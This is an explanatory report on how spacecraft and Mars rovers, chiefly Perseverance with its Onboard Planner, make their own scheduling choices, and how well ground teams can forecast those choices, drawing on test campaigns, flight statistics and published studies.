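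Two later satellites flew an onboard planner called CASPER: Earth Observing One for over 12 years, and IPEX, a small experimental satellite, for 14 months in 2013 and 2014. Reich and Chien describe how their teams tested it before relying on it in orbit. The teams ran complete scenarios with the expected values, then with random variations in those values, and then with variations in what happened during execution as well. This resembles the method that Perseverance's team dropped from daily planning, but it was meant to find faults in the software rather than to forecast a particular day.

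Reich and Chien judged that scenarios alone were not enough for Perseverance, because the rover is more complex than either satellite, conditions on Mars vary more than those in orbit, and a rover's activities are harder to predict. Its testers therefore wrote most of their 182 test cases around single functions, such as heating or the handover between plans. They also converted real plans from the rover's first 500 or so sols into tests. The converted plans replaced a formal Monte Carlo test campaign, which Reich and Chien say would have been critical if the planner had controlled the rover from landing.

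The testers used four copies of increasing realism:

| Test system | Planner code | Other flight software | Flight computer | Battery, heating and mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plansim | real | simulated | simulated | simulated |
| Workstation test set | real | real | simulated | simulated |
| Mission system testbed | real | real | real | simulated |
| Vehicle system testbed | real | real | real | real |

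Engineers could write and correct tests quickly on the simplest system, and they ran most of the official tests on the workstation version. Only the full test rover has real motors and a real battery, but it operates on Earth, so engineers cannot use it to measure how long a motor takes to warm up on a winter morning in Jezero Crater.

Engineers need a long flight record to find out how well a ground copy of the planner forecasts the spacecraft's decisions. ASTERIA, a small space telescope, flew a planner called MEXEC only from 4 to 20 September 2019, so its team would have had at most 17 days of forecasts to compare with telemetry. By Chien's count, Perseverance's team had over 700 sols to compare by December 2025, including a Martian winter.

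## Which choices do teams leave to the spacecraft?

A team can also improve its forecasts by giving the spacecraft fewer choices. Perseverance's operators set these limits in the plan file, separately for each activity. The same flight software can therefore follow something close to a fixed command sequence on one sol and rearrange most of the day on another. The table lists the main kinds of limit, from tightest to loosest.

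| Limit | What the spacecraft decides | What the ground can still forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed start time | whether the activity can run | when it starts, if it runs |
| Execution window | when to start within the window | the earliest and latest start |
| Required order | how early or late each activity runs | which activity follows which |
| Optional activity | whether to run it | the required activities, and the most that the extras could use |
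| Approved alternatives | which version to run | a short list of outcomes |
| Free choice of goals | what to do | only the totals that the team has capped |

### Times and order

Waldram recounts that when the project introduced the planner to Perseverance's scientists, it promised them that the software would change only the timing of their activities. The scientists would still decide what an activity contained and when it was allowed to happen. Connell and colleagues explain that operators can set an execution window of any length, either in Mars time or relative to an event. The shortest window, called a "pin", allows a single start time.

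Pinning an activity to a single start time lets the team know when it will start, but makes it less certain that the activity will run at all. Suppose the team pins an observation to 12:00, and the activity before it, which uses the same mast, runs until 12:04. The observation misses its only start time, so the rover drops it. With a window from 12:00 to 12:30, it would have started four minutes late. Operators who mainly need to know what the rover will have done by evening are often better off with the wider window.

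Windows are harder to set when one onboard activity contains several observations, each with its own allowed times. At first, the ground tools let the combined activity start only when all the windows overlapped, to avoid breaking a promise to any science team. If one observation could start between 10:00 and 12:00 and the next between 11:30 and 14:00, the activity had to start between 11:30 and 12:00, even though the rover could start the first at 11:00, finish it at 11:45 and go straight on to the second. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the science teams found this rule too strict and accepted a looser calculation that should work 99 percent of the time.

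Teams can narrow the forecast by requiring activities to happen in a certain order, without fixing their times. Suppose a one-hour drive and a set of images may each start at 10:00 or later. If the images have to follow the drive, they cannot start before about 11:00, and the team knows they will show the rover's new surroundings.

### Perseverance's two stages

The team gave the planner more freedom in two stages. In the first, starting in October 2023, activities could start early or late and take more or less time than planned, but they stayed in the same order. Waldram compares this to an accordion. The planner could already reorder activities, so the ground tools added ordering constraints to every plan. They also limited how far an activity could shift and how many could run at once. Connell and colleagues say the extra programming was worth it because it built trust and let the team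 spread out its testing.

In 2022, Gaines and colleagues wrote that this stage was meant to let the rover finish early and sleep, which saves energy for later sols. On the example sol from the first section, a first-stage plan includes no activities to fill the 95 spare minutes, so the rover sleeps. Operators can forecast roughly where the rover will be and what it will have photographed. They are less sure of the exact times and of the battery's charge, which will probably be higher than they predicted.

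This cautious start gave up much of the benefit. Waldram says the first-stage rules constrained plans so heavily that neither the rover nor its operators could make full use of the planner. Apart from urgent fixes, lifting those rules became the team's highest priority for the system. The second stage let the planner reorder activities within the operators' constraints, extend drives and add optional activities. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, the last of the capabilities the operations team wanted came in May 2024.

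Optional activities are fairly easy to allow for in a forecast if the team ranks them below all the required ones. Three optional activities could run in eight combinations, but operators don't have to study them all, because the lowest battery charge and the largest data volume usually come from running all three activities. Their timing is harder to predict. In one case Waldram describes, an optional film of dust devils ran two hours earlier than planned, which happened to be a better time to see them.

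Extending a drive affects the forecast more. The battery must stay above 40 percent, so the team on the ground can allow a drive only as much time as the predicted charge supports. The rover usually has more charge than predicted, and it can often start driving sooner because earlier activities finish early. Operators therefore let the drive continue until a set time of day, with commands that stop it if the charge falls too low. They know the latest time the drive can end and the lowest charge it can leave, but not how far the rover will go.

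Curiosity has no onboard planner, but it now has a small part of the first-stage freedom. Electronic Specifier's *NASA engineers give Curiosity Rover more autonomy on Mars* reports that the rover can start its nap early if it finishes its work early, which trims 10 to 20 minutes from a day's activities. If sleeping rather than idling improves the energy balance by 130 watts, as in the battery example above, that saves about 22 to 43 watt-hours. This is modest compared with the three extra hours of activity per sol described as possible in the 2016 study. But the early nap makes the rover almost no harder for operators to predict, because the only effect on the next plan is a fuller battery. Curiosity's engineers have also begun to combine activities, for example by having the rover send data while it drives. They choose these combinations on the ground, so the forecast already includes them.

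### Choosing between versions of an activity

A rover with spare time and energy could use them to do a better version of an activity already in its plan. *Enabling Limited Resource-Bounded Disjunction in Scheduling* (Agrawal, Chi and colleagues, 2019) studies how Perseverance's planner might do this with a switch group, a set of versions of one activity that differ only in how much time, energy and data they use. The planner must schedule exactly one of them. In their example, a mosaic of 1×4, 2×4 or 4×4 images takes 100, 200 or 400 seconds. The team wants the largest version unless it would prevent the planner from scheduling another required activity.

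The planner cannot backtrack, so if it places the large mosaic first, it may have to drop a required activity with a lower priority. Placing the mosaic last tends to leave gaps in the schedule and causes problems for any activity that depends on the mosaic.

One solution is a guard, a limit that the ground calculates in advance from a schedule containing only the smallest version. The time guard requires a larger version to end no later than the smallest one would have ended in that schedule. If that time is T and version i lasts dᵢ, then

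latest start of version i = T − dᵢ

The more successful of two energy guards, the "sol-wide" guard, sets aside energy for the required activities that remain:

charge after the larger version ≥ minimum charge at handover + energy needed by the remaining activities

Here is an example with invented numbers. The small, medium and large mosaics take 10, 20 and 40 minutes and use 20, 40 and 80 watt-hours. In the ground's schedule, a drive ends at 12:00 and the small mosaic runs until 12:10. To finish by 12:10, the medium mosaic must start by 11:50 and the large one by 11:30. The battery must hold 1,000 watt-hours at handover, and the remaining activities will use 300 watt-hours more than the generator supplies, so a larger mosaic must leave at least 1,300 watt-hours in the battery.

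| Drive ends | Charge at that time | Largest version the time guard allows | Largest version the energy guard allows | Version that runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 1,330 Wh | small | small | small |
| 11:45 | 1,360 Wh | medium | medium | medium |
| 11:25 | 1,375 Wh | large | medium | medium |
| 11:25 | 1,400 Wh | large | large | large |

In the third case, the large mosaic would leave 1,295 watt-hours, 5 too few. If the drive ends by 11:30, the spacecraft takes the large mosaic with a charge of 1,380 watt-hours and the medium one with 1,379. No ground forecast is that precise, so operators often cannot predict which version will run, but they can work out how the results would differ. The larger versions always finish by 12:10, which protects the activities that follow, and the energy used varies by at most 60 watt-hours. But the largest mosaic has four times as many images as the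 smallest, and the guards in the study did not cover data volume. The team would therefore have to reserve room in the relay pass for the largest.

Agrawal and colleagues also tried running the scheduler several times in a row. The rover plans with the smallest version of the mosaic until shortly before it is due. It then tries a schedule with the largest version, and moves to the next size down if a required activity drops out. This imitates backtracking and needs no calculation on the ground. But operators would have to simulate the whole process to see how close the decision will be, whereas with guards they have figures such as 11:30 and 1,300 watt-hours before uplink, which they can compare with their forecast.

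The study compared the methods by taking eight typical sols planned for Perseverance, making ten variants of each, and simulating every variant 20 times at various starting charges. A planner that always chose the largest version dropped a required activity about once every 4 sols, and one that always chose the middle version did so about once every 14. An earlier study had found a rate of about once every 90 sols. With either kind of guard, the planner dropped no required activities. It also dropped none with repeated scheduling, provided that it kept the smallest version once the rover had committed to it.

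Among these safe methods, the sol-wide guard and repeated scheduling starting 15 minutes before the mosaic chose larger versions most often and came closest to an ideal scheduler that knew every duration in advance. The other energy guard did worse because it checked the charge at one fixed time of day, even when the rover was running well ahead of schedule. The simulations left out activities that run longer than predicted, so it is unclear how well any of the methods would protect the required activities from an overrun.

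The time guard is also strict, allowing a larger mosaic only if earlier work finishes early, even if the afternoon is empty. To loosen it, Agrawal and colleagues changed the ground schedule to place the smallest version as late as possible, which gave the larger ones a later deadline. Required activities then began to drop out of the schedule, about once every 25 sols with one energy guard and once every 10 with the other.

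### Branches written in advance

The versions in a switch group leave the rover in much the same state. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had earlier worked on plans whose alternatives could differ much more. *Increased Flexibility and Robustness of Mars Rovers*, by Bresina, Golden and colleagues, describes the Contingent Rover Language. The team used it in February 1999 to command Marsokhod, a six-wheeled test rover, in the Mojave Desert. A plan in this language has a main sequence and branches that leave it at particular points. It can also have a library of alternate plans, which the software may start at any point if their conditions hold. The researchers left loops out of the language to keep plans simple enough to verify.

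Bresina and Washington's *Robustness via run-time adaptation of contingent plans* describes a rover that must find out what a rock is made of. A spectrometer on the arm gives the best data but is the most likely to fail, for instance because the arm cannot make proper contact with a rough surface. A spectrometer on the mast is the first backup, and a camera is the second. The software picks the branch of the plan with the highest expected utility, which combines the value of each result with the chance of getting it.

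Suppose a rover can take a reading with its arm, worth 10 points, or with its mast, worth 6. At 13:00 the arm has a 70 percent chance of success and the mast 90 percent, so their expected values are 7 and 5.4, and the rover uses the arm. By 14:30, after two failed attempts, less time is left and the arm's chance has fallen to 40 percent. Its expected value is now 4, so the rover switches to the mast. Because the best choice depends on the time, Bresina and Washington calculate the utility of the rest of the plan for each possible start time.

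Ground staff can list the possible endings of such a plan, but the list grows quickly. Three two-way branches in a row can give eight endings, and an alternate plan that can start at many points adds more. Bresina and Washington conclude that a plan covering every event would be too large to build, verify or transmit. They propose letting the rover skip steps or merge an alternate plan into the current one. Ground staff can check each alternate plan against the flight rules beforehand, but the rover still has to check the merged plan, because two plans that are safe separately may conflict.

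Deciding where to put the branches is also hard. Bresina and colleagues had their ground planner add branches only where the expected benefit was greatest. In *Contingency Planning for Planetary Rovers*, Dearden, Meuleau and colleagues point out that most research on planning under uncertainty had assumed very simple actions and ignored continuous time and resources, both of which a Mars rover has to deal with.

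Perseverance's team has a rule against large branches in a plan, so a sol (Martian day) planned for driving never becomes one for drilling. A plan that allowed for both would need two sets of commands, and the team would have to write, simulate and check both sets within one shift.

The software could represent a simple branch of this kind, since the plan file can make one activity depend on the failure of another. The rule is therefore the operations team's choice. If drilling fails at 11:00 and the plan contains no drive, the rover cannot use the afternoon to move on, however much energy it has. The team accepts this loss so that it can prepare for one kind of day at a time.

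### Checking a threshold

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) designed an experiment, VAMOS, that gives a satellite a choice without requiring it to build a schedule. Wörle and Lenzen (2013) explain in *Ground Assisted Onboard Planning Autonomy with VAMOS* that a low-orbiting satellite needs at least two ground contacts to react to an event, one to send the data down and another to receive new commands. Ground planners must also assume the worst case for quantities such as memory use, so they leave out observations that would often have fit.

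With VAMOS, the ground sends a basic timeline and a set of possible extensions, such as extra images. For each extension it also sends a threshold for one or more telemetry values. One second before an extension is due to start, the satellite compares the telemetry with the thresholds. It then activates the extension or discards it. The ground calculates the threshold this way:

threshold = forecast value at the time of the decision + smallest amount of room left afterwards

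For example, suppose the ground predicts that the memory will be 60 percent full when the satellite decides whether to take an extra image. With the image and the later work, it will peak at 85 percent. That leaves 15 percent free, so the threshold is 60 plus 15, or 75 percent. The satellite takes the image if it measures 70 percent and skips it if it measures 80. If the ground had predicted 70 percent instead of 60, the peak would be 95 percent, with 5 percent free, and the threshold would still be 75. An error in the starting state cancels out, so the ground needs to forecast only how much memory the satellite will use after the decision. This avoids the problem Perseverance's planners have with a starting state many hours in the future, at least for a resource whose uses simply add up.

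The calculation also protects important work, because for each extension the ground team assumes that all compatible higher-priority extensions will run, including later ones. A minor image in the morning therefore cannot use memory that a more important one needs in the afternoon. Operators can't tell which extensions will run, but they know that each will run in full or not at all, and that the planned work will fit if their forecast of later use is right.

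The second part of VAMOS allows more freedom. If the satellite detects a fire, it copies a command template and fills in the time and camera angle for another image. This new extension must pass the same kind of check. Operators cannot predict when or where a fire will appear. Wörle and Lenzen acknowledge that an unexpected fire image can upset the priorities, because it and a low-priority image may together use up the room for an observation of medium priority.

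*Onboard Planning and Scheduling Autonomy within the Scope of the FireBird Mission* (Lenzen, Wörle and colleagues, 2014) presents the final design as limited autonomy that keeps most of the advantages of ground planning. The team intended to begin with a simulation mode in which the satellite would only log its decisions, so that engineers could compare them with the ground system's. VAMOS was a secondary goal of the BIROS satellite, which operated from June 2016 to December 2020, according to eoPortal's *BIROS (Bi-spectral InfraRed Optical System)*. The two DLR papers predate the launch, so they support the method's logic but provide no flight results.

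### Choosing the goals

When a spacecraft picks its own goals, how much the ground team can still forecast seems to depend largely on how far the choice affects the rest of the plan. Hazelrig and colleagues recall that in 2007 engineers proposed adding two programs to the Mars Exploration Rovers, which had landed in 2004. AEGIS chooses its own targets for observation, and CASPER is an onboard planner that was already flying on Earth Observing One. The mission approved only AEGIS. Curiosity's designers also considered an onboard scheduler and left it out, though the rover later received AEGIS.

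Missions let rovers choose which rocks to observe years before they let rovers schedule their own activities. One likely reason is that choosing between two rocks within a single observation barely changes the battery charge or the next drive, whereas a scheduler can move every activity in the sol. If a spacecraft can add observations on its own, the team has to cap the time, energy and data those observations may use.

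### What Perseverance's team left switched off

The Onboard Planner has several features that the mission does not use and has no plans to use. Hazelrig and colleagues ranked 16 of the planner's features by usefulness, which they measured by time and energy saved and science gained. Reordering and optional activities, the main freedoms of the second stage, came sixth and seventh. The unused features they ranked came lower.

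| Unused feature | What it would allow | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred time | start as close as possible to a chosen time | 8 |
| Switch groups | choose among versions of an activity | 11 |
| Expanding activities | continue an activity until time or energy runs out | 12 |
| Pausing | interrupt an activity for a relay pass and resume it | 13 |

Waldram also lists dependencies that combine many conditions and optimizing the plan for data volume. He says the reasons varied, but in every case the feature would have helped operations too little to justify the work of testing it, writing procedures for it and rehearsing it. Connell and colleagues add that adding capabilities does not always improve software, because operators have to keep all of them in mind during a short shift.

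The mission has partial substitutes. Drives already expand in practice, because their commands determine when to stop. Operators could imitate a switch group by making a small mosaic required and the remaining images optional. The rover might then have to warm up and aim the camera twice, and the light could change between the two sets, but the team would not have to test a new feature.

Operators have no equally easy substitute for a preferred time. Suppose a scientist wants an image at noon but would accept any time from 11:00 to 13:00. The planner starts activities as early as it can, so it will tend to choose 11:00. To get an image near noon, operators have to narrow the window, perhaps to between 11:45 and 12:15. The rover may then sit idle until the window opens, and it will lose the image if earlier work overruns by too much. The narrower window removes some of the flexibility that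 justified the planner, even though the scientist would have accepted the wider one.

Some limits come from the hardware, and operators cannot relax them. Waldram explains that turning the heater for the rover's sample handling arm on or off puts extra mechanical load on the arm, which could upset its force measurements or damage it. The team therefore keeps the rover awake through several activities in a row, although the planner would normally let it sleep between them. SHERLOC, an instrument on the rover's main arm, has a narrow range of safe temperatures and does not tolerate flexible heating times well. The team has to give up some energy savings for these activities even if it trusts the planner completely.

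## What happened when Perseverance's planner took over daily operations?

The Onboard Planner took control of Perseverance's daily plans on 5 October 2023, the rover's 934th sol. The project originally wanted to start using it within 90 days of the landing in February 2021. But Moffi and colleagues show that the project paused work on the planner in April 2020, ten months before landing, and resumed it only in May 2022. By then the team had run the rover with fixed sequences for over a year, so it had a proven method to fall back on.

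### Trials, training and a way back

In July and November 2022, the team ran plans on the full test rover at JPL, and the second test included the first drive under the planner's control. Three trials on Mars followed between May and July 2023. In the first, the planner had control for about 30 minutes and ran only dummy activities, which moved none of the rover's mechanisms. It started activities early or late and aborted any that ran long. The second trial also used dummy activities but added communication windows, sleep and heating. In the third, the planner ran real science and engineering work for a whole sol.

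All three succeeded, but Waldram notes that engineers had written these plans well in advance. The trials therefore tested the software, while the August 2023 rehearsal tested whether operators could plan with it on a normal schedule. They had to rehearse on their days off from the real rover, and JPL had rarely, if ever, attempted such a rehearsal during a Mars surface mission. The team fully met every objective but one, because heating that continued across the handover between two plans worked only partly.

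More than 150 staff took part in a "flight school" in July 2023, which had seven sessions and over ten hours of material. The OBP Chair, the specialist who produced the as-run plans for the first six months, also worked with the uplink and downlink teams and helped operators when they saw things their training didn't yet cover. The team intended the role to be temporary and later divided its duties among other engineers.

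Hazelrig and colleagues reproduce the team's criteria for going back to the master sequence, most of which concern workload. A ten-hour shift was acceptable on the first day if the causes looked like one-off problems, but the team would reassess if several single-sol plans in a row took 8 to 8.5 hours. It would also add up the workarounds for each role, multiplying each workaround's complexity by how long it would last. Operators were most nervous about heating, and would probably go back if the thermal system "even so much as looks at us weirdly".

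None of the criteria limited how far a sol could depart from its forecast. The team was apparently willing to accept a looser forecast as long as it could check its commands and finish its plans on time.

The team never had to use the criteria. Up to September 2025, it had returned to fixed sequences only in special circumstances, such as solar conjunction (when the Sun interferes with radio contact with Mars) and flight software updates.

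### Two years of flight

These are the totals that Waldram and Chien give for the planner's time in control.

| | To 29 January 2025 | To 25 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 |
| Sols covered | 429 | 656 |
| Planning runs | 6,917 | 10,688 |
| Activities that operators requested and the rover ran | 7,810 | 11,864 |
| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km |
| Images | over 70,000 | over 105,000 |
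| Rock cores | 4 | 8 |

The rover ran about 18 requested activities a sol. Gaines counts more than 22,000 activities in roughly the first year, of which operators requested over 7,000. The planner added about two activities for each one requested, presumably heating, awake periods and the like, so most entries in a forecast schedule come from the planner rather than a person.

One of the cores, Sapphire Canyon, may preserve evidence of ancient microbial life. The rover took it on sol 1215, in the middle of a three-sol plan. The team was evidently willing to use the planner for its most valuable work, though Perseverance had also collected cores with fixed sequences.

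### What the rover gained

The planner saved the most energy when something went wrong. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, by Verma, Maimone and colleagues, describes two attempts to take a core, on sols 942 and 947, that failed when fault protection reacted to odd readings from position sensors. Each time, the planner cancelled the remaining heating and awake time for the failed activity and everything that depended on it. This saved about 1,000 watt-hours, or nearly 40 percent of the battery's charge, so the rover could try again without first spending a sol recharging. It finished the core on the third attempt, in a weekend plan that also had room for a drive of more than 300 meters. Verma and colleagues estimate that with fixed sequences, the team would have needed three more planning cycles after that weekend to get as far.

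Chien considers this kind of gain more valuable than extra observations. If the rover finishes a step with more energy left, the team can skip a recharge sol and start the next step sooner.

Starting drives earlier and cutting them off slightly later added nearly 800 meters of driving between October 2023 and September 2024. The gain was tens of meters on an average drive and 75 meters on the best one. These gains appear to be measured against a version of each plan with fixed times and full margins. If so, this is the team's closest like-for-like comparison so far, although the fixed version is itself an estimate.

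Operators also learned to take advantage of the flexible heating. On sols 1002 and 1226, they ended a drive by turning the rover so that the next morning's sun would warm its wheel motors. The rover's heading can make a difference of several hours in when the motors stop needing heat.

The planner also made the rover more tolerant of cold. Between sols 142 and 777, activities failed eight times because a part was still too cold when its scheduled heating ended. Verma and colleagues say the planner has largely eliminated this problem. On sol 1250, near the coldest time of the year, heating the arm's wrist and turret took almost 30 minutes longer than expected from models or past experience. A fixed sequence would have tried to move the arm anyway and failed. The planner waited, and the rover completed both the arm work and a later drive, so the team avoided spending two planning cycles on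 recovery.

The evidence that the planner improved the science is weaker. SHERLOC has both a minimum and an ideal operating temperature. Fixed sequences allowed extra time for heating as a precaution, so the instrument was often warmer than ideal when an observation began. The planner can start heating later on a warm day, or begin the observation sooner if its start time is flexible. Chien and Gaines both report better results from SHERLOC, but neither quantifies the improvement.

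Chien found in an informal analysis that 96 percent of optional activities ran, and that they added about 7.7 percent to the rover's direct activities from sol 1319 on. Anyone forecasting a sol can therefore assume that an optional activity will run and usually be right. The high success rate also suggests that operators could have added more optional activities. If they had filled all the spare time and energy, the planner would have had to leave out more than 4 percent of them.

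In October 2026, Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity, paper finds* reported a broader figure, a gain of more than 10 percent in science productivity. That is plausible given the 7.7 percent from optional activities alone, but any such figure depends on an estimate of what the rover would have done without the planner.

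### Saved energy that the team could not use

Verma and colleagues estimate that in its first year the planner saved about 10 percent of the energy the rover's generator produced. This was more than 20 percent of the energy left after essential loads such as the core electronics, survival heating and communications. Only about half of the saved energy went into extra or faster work. The battery had no room to store the rest, and the planner used it up by keeping the computer awake.

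For a generator that produces 100 watts, the unused half is about 125 watt-hours a sol. That would power about 37 minutes of driving or observing, by the rule of thumb from the Curiosity study. Over the year, Perseverance discarded more than twice as much energy as it used for all its driving.

The main cause was the ground forecast. Operators regularly planned sols in which the predicted charge fell to the allowed minimum, but the actual charge stayed above that minimum all year by more than 12 percent of the battery's capacity. According to Verma and colleagues, that margin was enough energy for almost two hours of driving, or more than 200 meters. They attribute it to activities finishing early, general caution, and a power model that treats a fluctuating load as constant.

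Some of the discarded energy was still useful to the team. A rover that begins a plan with a fuller battery has a higher predicted charge throughout, so operators can include activities that would otherwise fail the ground model's checks. The plan may pass because of energy that the rover later discards. Verma and colleagues think this has sometimes changed the order or pace of the rover's work, but they could not measure the effect.

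### Why the counts of failures differ

The team has published four counts of anomaly reports, which engineers file when something goes wrong or surprises them, in flight or on the ground.

| Source | Date of talk | What it counts | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffi and colleagues | December 2024 | the whole Simple Planner system | 19 |
| Gaines | February 2025 | flaws in the Onboard Planner's flight software | 5, of which 2 involved a lost activity |
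| Reich and Chien | February 2025 | Onboard Planner problems discovered in flight | 6 |
| Waldram | March 2025 | anything related to the new system, including ground tools | 25, of which 6 involved failed activities |

Most of the difference comes from what each count includes. Waldram deliberately counted broadly, because Simple Planner includes almost everything that changed in operations in October 2023. His 25 reports even include cases where operators were still learning the system. Gaines counts only flaws in the code on the rover. The rise from 19 to 25 probably reflects the months between the two talks.

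Waldram scores the two lost activities in Gaines's count as one and a half. In one case, the rover rejected a plan file when the team activated it through an orbiter. In the other, an activity failed to schedule, which Waldram scores as a half because the software was only part of the cause. He apparently assigned the other half to the heating data, which would explain his total of three and a half there. Neither Gaines nor Reich and Chien explain why one talk has five reports and the other, two weeks later, has six. The extra report may concern the planner without revealing a flaw in its code.

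The count of five or six is useful to an engineer who wants to reuse the flight software, but Waldram's count is more relevant to a mission deciding whether to adopt this way of working, because an activity fails just as completely when the fault is in a table from the ground. The planner nearly ended failures in which a sequence started before the hardware was warm, but it also needed new heating data, which caused other failures.

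Only six activities failed, compared with the 7,810 that ran by January 2025. But the anomaly reports don't measure how often the forecast was wrong, because operators may have no reason to file one when an activity starts two hours late and still succeeds. Gaines mentions activities that ran later because they could not be scheduled at the expected time, but he doesn't say how many there were.

### What else changed

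Nearly all this evidence comes from people who built, tested or operated the system. That includes the most recent overview, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026). They have the telemetry and know it best, and they openly report wasted energy and unresolved problems. But they also had years of work at stake, and their talks describe the planner as "overwhelmingly successful".

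The team did not run a controlled comparison, for example by alternating between the planner and fixed sequences over similar terrain. Reconstructing what would have happened without the planner is hard because one saved sol changes every later plan. Verma and colleagues call the alternative paths "nearly impossible to project accurately".

Terrain alone can hide the planner's effect on driving distance. For two months in 2024, the ground was too rough for the rover's autonomous navigation, and 35 drives averaged 43 meters, compared with 130 meters for autonomous drives. That 87-meter difference is larger than the most the planner added to any single drive. In June 2025, Perseverance set a record of 411.7 meters in one sol. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) attributes the record to the operations team's efforts to start driving as soon as the motors were warm and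 continue as late as possible. The planner may have helped with the early start, but the team also had to work out how the tilt of the ground would affect sunlight in the cameras.

The rover received new driving software in August 2025. The robotics team also lost 25 people between September 2024 and December 2025 through layoffs, budget cuts and other departures, and wildfires near JPL stopped operations for twelve days in January 2025. Some of these changes would have raised the rover's output and others lowered it, so a simple comparison of the years before and after October 2023 would be weak evidence of the planner's effect.

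Planning also became faster, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the planner. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the average shift for a single-sol plan fell by another hour after the planner's introduction, to under six hours, still longer than the five hours the project originally wanted. Over the same period, the team was automating its ground tools and gaining experience with them. It had also introduced planning by constraints in August 2023, six weeks before the planner took control. Curiosity's team had cut its own shift to about 7 hours by 2020 without an onboard planner.

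Moffi and colleagues cite an early estimate that the system would save about 70 sols over the primary mission. Nobody can check that estimate against the flight record, because the planner did not take over until the extended mission.

The evidence that the planner saved energy is stronger than the evidence that it made planning faster, because the mechanism is simple and visible in telemetry. When activities end early, the rover sleeps longer. The exact size of the saving is less certain, since it depends on how much energy the rover would have used with fixed sequences.

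### How well the team could forecast the rover

The best published evidence on forecasting concerns the battery. Verma and colleagues looked at 45 three-sol weekend plans up to September 2024. By the third sol, the actual charge often exceeded the forecast by at least 30 percent of the battery's capacity, even when nothing had failed. The error grew with the length of the plan, as it had on Curiosity.

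Yet the charge at the end of these plans was fairly consistent, above 90 percent in 35 of them and below 80 percent in only one. Someone who always guessed "above 90 percent" would have been right 78 percent of the time. The charge was hard to forecast mainly because the power model was biased, and better calibration could correct much of that bias without restricting the planner.

The battery regularly ended up nearly full partly because the team wasn't using the available energy. Verma and colleagues expect operators to start letting drives continue until the measured charge reaches its limit. The final charge would then depend more on the terrain and the length of the drive, so the simple guess would fail more often.

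The planner seems to have made it easier to predict whether an activity would happen and harder to predict when. On sol 1250, a forecast that the rover would complete its arm work and its drive was correct, even though the predicted heating time was off by half an hour. With a fixed sequence, the same error would have made the whole forecast wrong. The 96 percent success rate for optional activities also suggests that completion was easier to predict, but it covers only activities the team chose because they were likely to fit.

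The team's talks from 2024 and 2025 don't compare forecast and actual start times over many sols or report how often the order of activities changed. The team could calculate both from its simulations and as-run plans. Until it publishes those results, Hazelrig and colleagues' view that operators can generally tell how a sol will go rests mostly on the experience of the people who plan sols.

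## How are power and data forecast when a spacecraft picks its own observations?

People choose every observation in a Perseverance plan before uplink, even the optional ones, and the Onboard Planner only moves or drops them. Some instruments and satellites have more freedom because their software uses one measurement to decide what to measure next. The forecast then depends on what is in the rock or under the clouds, which planners don't know when they write the plan.

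Power and data use are easier to forecast when the spacecraft only changes the time of an observation than when it adds new ones. An image taken at 12:45 instead of 14:00 produces about the same amount of data and, apart from heating, uses about the same energy, so the team can add up the day's totals without knowing the start time. If a satellite takes an extra image whenever it finds a lava flow, the team doesn't know how many images there will be. It also may not know where the camera will point, how long it will stay there, or how well the images will compress. Running an exact copy of the software on the ground doesn't help much, because its decisions depend on images the satellite hasn't taken yet.

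### A time budget for interesting minerals

PIXL, an X-ray spectrometer on Perseverance's arm, makes small choices of this kind within a single observation. *Adaptive Sampling with PIXL on the Mars Perseverance Rover* (Lawson, Kizovski and colleagues, 2024) describes a common type of scan that covers 5 by 7 millimeters of rock in 2,337 points. PIXL measures each point for 10 seconds, and the scan takes about 10 hours, usually overnight. Longer measurements would be more precise, but the night is too short to lengthen them all. Scientists can't know beforehand which points will contain a particular mineral, according to JPL's *Here's How AI Is Changing NASA's Mars Rover Science*.

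PIXL therefore adds a "long dwell", typically of 30 seconds, wherever the first 10 seconds look promising. Its software reduces each spectrum to 22 numbers, one for each chosen band of X-ray energies, and treats them as a vector ψ. Scientists send up to 32 rules, most of which are vectors of 22 weights, w. Such a rule triggers a long dwell if

w · ψ / (|w| |ψ|) > threshold

The left side runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two patterns match. The team fits the weights to earlier scans from Mars. In the phosphate rule, for instance, the largest weight is on the phosphorus band.

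The ground team also sets a maximum number of long dwells. For the common scan it is usually 45, which would take 22.5 minutes, so planners can add that time to the 10 hours and be sure the scan will fit. The number PIXL actually uses varies widely. Lawson and colleagues list 39 scans between sols 450 and 921 that allowed long dwells. PIXL reached the limit in 20 of them and used about two-thirds of the allowed dwells overall. On sol 567 it used 1 of 150, which took half a minute of the 75 minutes the team had set aside.

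On sol 865 the budget was too small, and PIXL used all 45 long dwells in the first half of the scan, mostly on phosphates. When Lawson and colleagues simulated the rest of the scan, they found three zirconium-rich points that would have triggered long dwells if any had been left. The cap kept the scan within its forecast, but the long dwells went to whichever minerals PIXL reached first. For carbonate-rich rocks, where long dwells added nothing to the results, Lawson and colleagues suggest using the carbonate rule less.

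Reserving the full budget makes sense for PIXL because using those 22.5 minutes for ordinary points instead would make the scan only about 6 percent larger. The full budget has also become a better guess of what PIXL will use. PIXL used all of it in 10 of the 12 scans listed after a new set of rules came into use on sol 847, compared with 10 of the 27 before that, although the rocks had changed too.

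Once ground software has the spectra from a past scan, it reproduces the scan's long dwells exactly. Engineers use the software to test new rules on data from previously scanned rocks, which gives them at least some idea of how often a rule will trigger on similar rocks.

### Picking rocks from a photograph

AEGIS, the program that chooses targets for the rovers' laser spectrometers, selects whole rocks. Estlin, Gaines and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer*, explain how it works on Curiosity. The rover takes a picture with its navigation camera, and AEGIS searches it for closed outlines, which are usually rocks. It measures the size, brightness, shape and position of each one and discards any that fall outside the scientists' limits. For example, the laser reaches only about seven meters. AEGIS then scores the remaining rocks:

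f = β₁α₁x₁ + β₂α₂x₂ + …

Each x is a measured property, such as size. The scientists set α to 1 if they prefer high values and −1 if they prefer low ones. They set β between 0 and 1, depending on how much the property matters. They also decide how many of the top-scoring rocks the laser should measure, typically three to five, and the pattern of laser points on each.

Operators can't tell which rocks AEGIS will pick, but they can limit how much power and data it uses. With three rocks and a grid of nine points on each, the laser will measure at most 27 points. It may measure fewer, because the team normally runs AEGIS in a mode that avoids false detections but misses some rocks.

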